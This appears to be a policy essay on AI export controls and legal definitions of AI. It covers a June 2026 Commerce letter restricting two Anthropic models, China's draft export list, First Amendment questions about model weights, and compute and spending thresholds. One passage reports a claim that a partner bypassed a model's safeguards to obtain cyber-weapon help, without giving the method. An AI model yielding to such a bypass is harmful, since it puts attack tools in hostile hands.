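On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security guessed at a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, but Bloomberg published the text four days after the order, and the department had cited something else. The instrument was an "is informed" letter, like the one that stopped Nvidia's H20. According to Mayer Brown, it rested on two powers:

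- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS can require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The department described the class of item only as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and gave no ECCN. Harvard Law Review considers it unlikely that the department could have used the control list, because BIS had rescinded the framework in May 2025. But GAO had found a month before the letter that 4E091 was still on the list. Relying on it would have been embarrassing, since the department had called the framework "ill-conceived". It also wouldn't have done what the government wanted. The framework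 let people use a model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), and it exempted most foreign employees of American companies, while Lutnick's letter covered both this kind of use and those employees.

The letter therefore raised the question of what exactly Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three answers.

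Model weights fit export control law best, because one person can transfer them to another. But Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, so a control on weights would have affected the company's foreign staff and almost none of its customers.

**The outputs** could be technology if they contain information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. A user abroad clearly receives the output. This theory might justify requiring a licence for working attack code, but the letter didn't specify particular outputs or the controlled items they would help with, so it also covered harmless requests, such as someone in Toronto asking for a recipe.

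Treating **access** to a model as an export is the broadest approach and the hardest to defend. Within the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who only queries a model never sees its weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion.

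The department's best argument for treating a model's answers as a release is distillation, since a foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can train an imitation on the answers. But under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why answering questions would be a release.

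The government had a disputed factual case for acting. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Even if Sacks is right, a risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence is a strange reason to shut out every Canadian.

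Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. In a second letter three days later, Lutnick found that there were "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. He also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with that model, but didn't mention Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls within days, so the courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

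### Licensing without a list

The letter also changed how developers see a supposedly voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had invited them to work with the government before releasing advanced models, and developers that had just seen what happened to Anthropic had a strong reason to agree. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said it would release its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

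Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center quotes a description of the models concerned as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Unlike 4E091, that wording contains no number and no exception for a closed model that an open one can match. Conner also asks whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which an allied government would need to know if it wanted to test a model itself.

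### China's draft list

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them on AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions among the additions. The bans would cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

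This part of the Chinese draft classifies a model by its training data and the users it serves. A ban might apply to a model trained on sensitive state records but not to an equally capable model trained without them. A foreign buyer couldn't tell the two apart by testing them, so the classification relies on what the developer discloses.

The draft treats online access differently from the June letter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not access through an API. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to install such a model on servers in Frankfurt, but not to give German customers API access to it from servers in Hangzhou.

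Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This seems to leave developers less freedom than the US exclusion does, because an American developer can take its weights outside the EAR by publishing them, while a Chinese developer with restricted technology might need permission to publish it. Trivium China, a research firm, had discussed reports in July that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on weights.

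| | 4E091 | June 2026 letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it identifies a model | Training compute | By name | Type of technology, training data and use |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence | Licence | Licence or ban, if the technology is on the list |
| Weights that anyone can download | Outside | Neither model was open | Exempt if already public; simplified licence for other open-source exports |
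| Using the model over a network | Outside | Licence | Outside |

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. The list isn't final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement.

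### Are weights speech?

If weights are speech, a US licence requirement for publishing them would be a prior restraint, a rule that requires the government's permission before speaking. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. The best precedents come from the 1990s, when US export controls on encryption software also covered publishing it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that the code was expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it ruled. The opinion has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely, according to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In 2000 another appeals court reached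 a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley*, where a law professor wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. The government had let the professor export the programs in a printed book but not as files.

These cases apply only partly to model weights. The judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody reads weights that way. At four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would fill about 93 million pages, and reading them all would teach a person nothing about how to write a better model. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, but they do it by running programs on them.

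Another article in Lawfare makes the opposing case, based on what models do. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to protection as "pure speech", which would require the government to meet the strictest constitutional test before restricting them. Models do produce essays and poems, but they can also manage a factory's purchasing or write an attack on a hospital's network. It's not obvious that a file of model weights counts as speech because some of its uses are expressive.

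Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them for what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it because the law targeted the program's function. BIS makes the same argument about encryption software in a note to the control list, which says it controls the software because of "its functional capacity" and not its informational value. BIS could add a similar note for weights.

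The argument that weights are protected speech matters most for open weights. A company that copies a closed model to its own subsidiary isn't publishing it, and requiring a licence for that transfer looks like ordinary trade regulation. Since the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published material, courts would probably have to rule on the argument for open weights only if the government removed that exclusion for weights, as it once did for encryption.

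In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights without waiting for an answer. In older cases on film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The June letter would have done badly by that standard, because it was secret, took effect at once and set no deadline for a decision.

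### Can anyone control a file?

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, take up one terabyte. They fit on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum and can be sent in about 13 minutes over a fast business connection (10 gigabits per second). BIS cited this ease of copying as a reason for strict controls, because a single leak could put a model permanently in the wrong hands, but it is also the main reason to doubt that controls would work.

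The encryption controls are a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s, supporters of an encryption program called PGP legally exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. The US government dropped most of its restrictions on publishing encryption code in 2000.

Weights are in some ways easier to control than encryption software. A competent programmer can rewrite an encryption program from a published description, but can't reproduce a model's weights that way. Only a few companies hold the weights of the most advanced closed models, and they have commercial reasons to guard them. The files are also large. If a developer limits the data leaving its servers to 10 megabits per second, stealing one terabyte takes about nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief would also need a rack of expensive chips to run the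 model for many users.

Listing model weights mostly affects companies that already intend to obey the law, because spies don't apply for licences. It can still make those companies protect their weights better. The licence exception in the 2025 framework required security measures wherever the weights were sent, and a company that wanted to serve customers from a data centre in Warsaw or São Paulo would have had to pay for them.

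Once weights are public, no licence requirement can recall them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that open models can catch up with the leading ones within a few quarters, that governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and that the firms providing access are often best placed to stop abuse. This is persuasive for models that an open one can already match, and BIS had conceded the point for those models in its second note to 4E091. But a few quarters may be worth having when a closed model is still ahead. If the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, for example, the software's owners can use that time to fix them.

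## Which ways of defining AI hold up best as the technology changes?

The US export control entry for model weights lasted 22 months. The OECD's definition of an AI system dates from 2019 and has been revised only once, partly because it was broad enough to cover a thermostat. How long a definition lasts is therefore a poor test by itself. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and uses them to compare very different kinds of definition.

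### Schuett's six requirements

The table gives Schuett's verdicts on definitions of "AI" and on three alternatives. (Schuett revised the paper after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so it discusses the proposal but not the final Act.)

| A definition should | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not cover things that need no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| not miss things that do | No | No | No | No |
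| be precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| make sense to non-experts | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| be easy to apply with the information people usually have | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cope with technical progress | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Some of these are legal requirements as well as good drafting. EU law must not go further than its aim requires, and courts in both the EU and the United States can strike down laws that are too vague to follow.

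Schuett concludes that legislators shouldn't use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. A chess program and a self-driving car are both AI, but only the car can hit a pedestrian. Schuett recommends that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and name its causes, combining several if necessary. Schuett's example is a law on facial recognition systems built with supervised learning and used by police.

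One objection is that courts deal with vague words all the time. Schuett replies that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. Another objection is that the EU's own proposal defined AI. Schuett called that definition an "empty shell" because the annexes of techniques and uses actually set the law's scope. That was fair in 2021, but legislators then deleted the annex of techniques, and the definition now determines whether the Lyon bank's regression faces the high-risk duties.

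A more serious objection is that every approach in the table leaves out things it should cover, so naming the risk mostly adds precision, and perhaps less than Schuett expected. Schuett thought it was easy to tell whether a system uses a given technique, but Commission departments were still arguing about logistic regression when the AI Act's definition took effect. Legislators also have to know about a risk before they can name it, which is hardest for general-purpose models. For much more capable future systems, Schuett suggests naming a capability such as recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI's ability to keep improving its own performance.

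*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that legal terms should match the vocabulary of engineers and international bodies, and that the boundary should lie where the law's duties begin. These aims can conflict. The EU borrowed "infers" from the OECD to match its vocabulary, but the Commission then read the word more narrowly to avoid regulating simple forecasts.

### When is a precise rule worth the cost?

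Schuett's requirements also conflict with each other. A number such as 10^26 is precise but needs updating, while "infers" can remain in a law for decades but leaves companies unsure what it covers. Lawyers call the first kind of provision a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is set. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge or official applies it. Rules take more work to write because officials have to study the problem first. Standards take more work to use because every company needs advice and someone has to work out what the law requires in every dispute.

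The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each product, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than about 92 products ($4.5 million ÷ $49,000). If officials have to rewrite the rule every two years at the same cost, each rewrite pays for itself only after about another hundred products.

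By this reasoning, AI law is partly backwards. Thousands of software firms have to work out whether their products "infer", while the few developers who train the largest models get a precise numerical threshold. The Commission issued guidelines to clarify the standard in advance, but they would have been more useful before the definition took effect. The precise test for chips makes more sense, since exporters ship chips constantly and can calculate a score from a data sheet.

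There is still a case for setting a numerical threshold at the frontier. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act, and a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training wants to know the requirements first. Rules can also be complicated, as with the US control on model weights, which required estimating how much compute it would take to match the best open model.

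### How a desktop Mac exceeded the limit

The best evidence on how numerical thresholds age comes from older US limits on computer exports. In the 1990s the government scored computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it also sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and exporters needed a licence to send them a computer above these scores:

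| Revision | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, after six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

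Ordinary products still overtook the threshold. On 1 July 1999, White House officials warned that by the autumn a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 MTOPS. On 31 August, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, whose 450 MHz version scored 2,775, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* Steve Jobs announced that the government classed it as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries. Apple then ran a television advertisement showing the computer surrounded by tanks, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*.

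The advertisement was an exaggeration, because the government never classified the G4 as a weapon and did not ban its sale to most of those countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's (later BIS) *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) allowed exporters to sell a G4 to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 if they notified the government first. Officials then had ten days to object and demand a licence application. Military buyers needed a licence from the start. A sale was practically impossible only in the few Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

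Officials had foreseen the problem two months before the launch. But a 1997 defence law required them to report to Congress and then wait about 180 days before raising the notification limit, so the limit stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000.

Raising the limits exempted desktop computers, but it didn't make them less useful to an army. The GAO testimony *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000) pointed out that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft, on machines that scored 4,000 to 6,000. The government raised the limits past that level because it considered such computers "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable", two terms that no law or regulation defined. Once ordinary products become dangerous enough, a threshold can't both cover dangerous computers and exempt widely sold ones.

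Buyers could also get around the limit by linking computers that were each below it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had built such clusters with scores of up to about 70,000, when the limit was 28,000. Officials sometimes raised the limit too early. They justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. When GAO checked in May 2002, only one of the ten was making them.

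The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, the 64-bit measure that the Wassenaar list still uses. MTOPS included calculations with short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for sound and video, so it overstated their scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The new measure multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if the computer has vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 otherwise. A vector machine that did one trillion operations a second scored 0.9, above the new limit of 0.75, while a non-vector machine twice as fast scored 0.6.

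The 2006 measure was an improvement for controlling nuclear simulations, but it suits AI chips so badly that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to create another score for them in 2022. Its limit also kept rising. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it for at least the fourth time, and it is now 70, more than 90 times its original level.

### Testing what a model can do

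A law could measure what a model can do rather than a proxy such as training compute. For example, it could cover any model that gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon in a standard test. A developer couldn't escape such a law by finding a more efficient algorithm. The AI Act partly takes this approach, because its compute threshold creates only a presumption about a model's capabilities.

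The weakness of defining AI by its dangerous properties is that someone has to test for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if these properties bring a developer under the law, it has a reason not to look for them. The developer could also test the model without the tools or reasoning time that customers will give it. And since dangerous abilities would probably emerge during training, a duty to train carefully might begin only after training ends.

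A test on one model can also miss what several models can do together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and each might pass the test alone. The test would wrongly catch other models, because one that helps vaccine researchers may score much like one that helps a weapon-maker, and a model can score well only because the questions were in its training data.

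Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage, after some other legal criterion has determined which developers must test.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which developers the law covers by how much they spend. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year, though the figure is only an illustration. An auditor can check a research budget, and nobody has to decide whether an update amounts to a new model. The law could also deal with risks that no test of a model would find, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales escapes the heavier duties in California and New York. Under this approach, it would be covered once it spent enough.

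A developer could try to avoid the law by dividing its research between subsidiaries. The authors answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the few firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide this. I expect developers that spend less to be the bigger gap, because the law covers a company that spends $1.2 billion on mediocre models but not a small one that builds a dangerous model for $50 million. The authors concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

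The proposal still needs a definition of AI. Its sample text counts spending on models meant to reach abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", the kind of comparison Schuett considers too vague for a law. An accountant would have to decide which of a firm's engineers were working towards such abilities.

A spending threshold also works only if frontier AI stays expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that ever-larger training runs kept development predictable and concentrated, because regulators could track the chips and energy. A change of method that weakens compute thresholds could eventually weaken spending thresholds too, though it would probably take longer because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch has been considering a related idea, a self-regulatory body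 whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

### Effects on people, and orders for single products

A law can also define AI systems by their effects on people, regardless of the model or its developer, as Canada's directive on automated decisions largely does. This kind of definition should last because jobs and loans change slowly, and a bank can't avoid it by switching from boosted trees to a points table. But regulators have to measure how much the software influenced a decision, and an employer can make that difficult by having a manager approve every result.

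The same approach can cover far too much if "decision" is defined loosely. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could have a "material impact" on access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that advertising a job on social media might have qualified, because the network's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. A definition based on decisions about individuals also misses harms that don't involve one, such as an attack on a power grid carried out with a model's help.

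An order that names a product requires no measurement, and the company can hardly dispute that the order covers it. But the order doesn't affect a rival with an equally capable model, and the same company could release a successor under another name until officials issue a new order. Such an order also restricts the product's harmless uses. In Kaplow's terms, the government pays for a new decision each time, and other companies learn little from it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from a US advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration is regularly blocking model releases on "unspecified criteria".

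These orders make most sense as a stopgap. The 2022 letter about Nvidia's A100 and H100 served as one, because a general rule soon followed.

### Who can update a definition?

Any definition with a number in it needs somebody to change the number. Current laws give that job to very different bodies.

| Definition | Who can change it | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None apparent by early December 2026 |
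| EU definition of "safety component" | Parliament and the Council, by a new law | Narrowed in July 2026 |
| California's definitions of frontier models and developers | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations | None; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| US thresholds for AI chips | BIS, by issuing a rule | Rewritten in October 2023, a year after the first version |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold as technology develops, but the article sets no date (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold a priority and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April, experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, according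 to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The EU's definition of "safety component" changed first, even though it was harder to change. Parliament and the Council had to pass a law to narrow it, and did so because the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. They were already amending the Act to postpone its deadlines, which probably helped more than any formal power to update the definition.

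California's legislators considered a faster way to update definitions. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law replaced that power with recommendations from the California Department of Technology. The department must favour definitions that are simple to apply, as Schuett would, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

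BIS can act much faster, but its record shows why fast action needs some checks. The 1997 defence law required presidents to justify each increase in the computer performance limit by examining foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that the report for the 2002 increase examined only foreign supply and assessed it incorrectly.

One recent definition, the US export control entry for model weights, was meant to adjust automatically as better open models appeared, but BIS repealed it before any exporter had to do the calculation it required.
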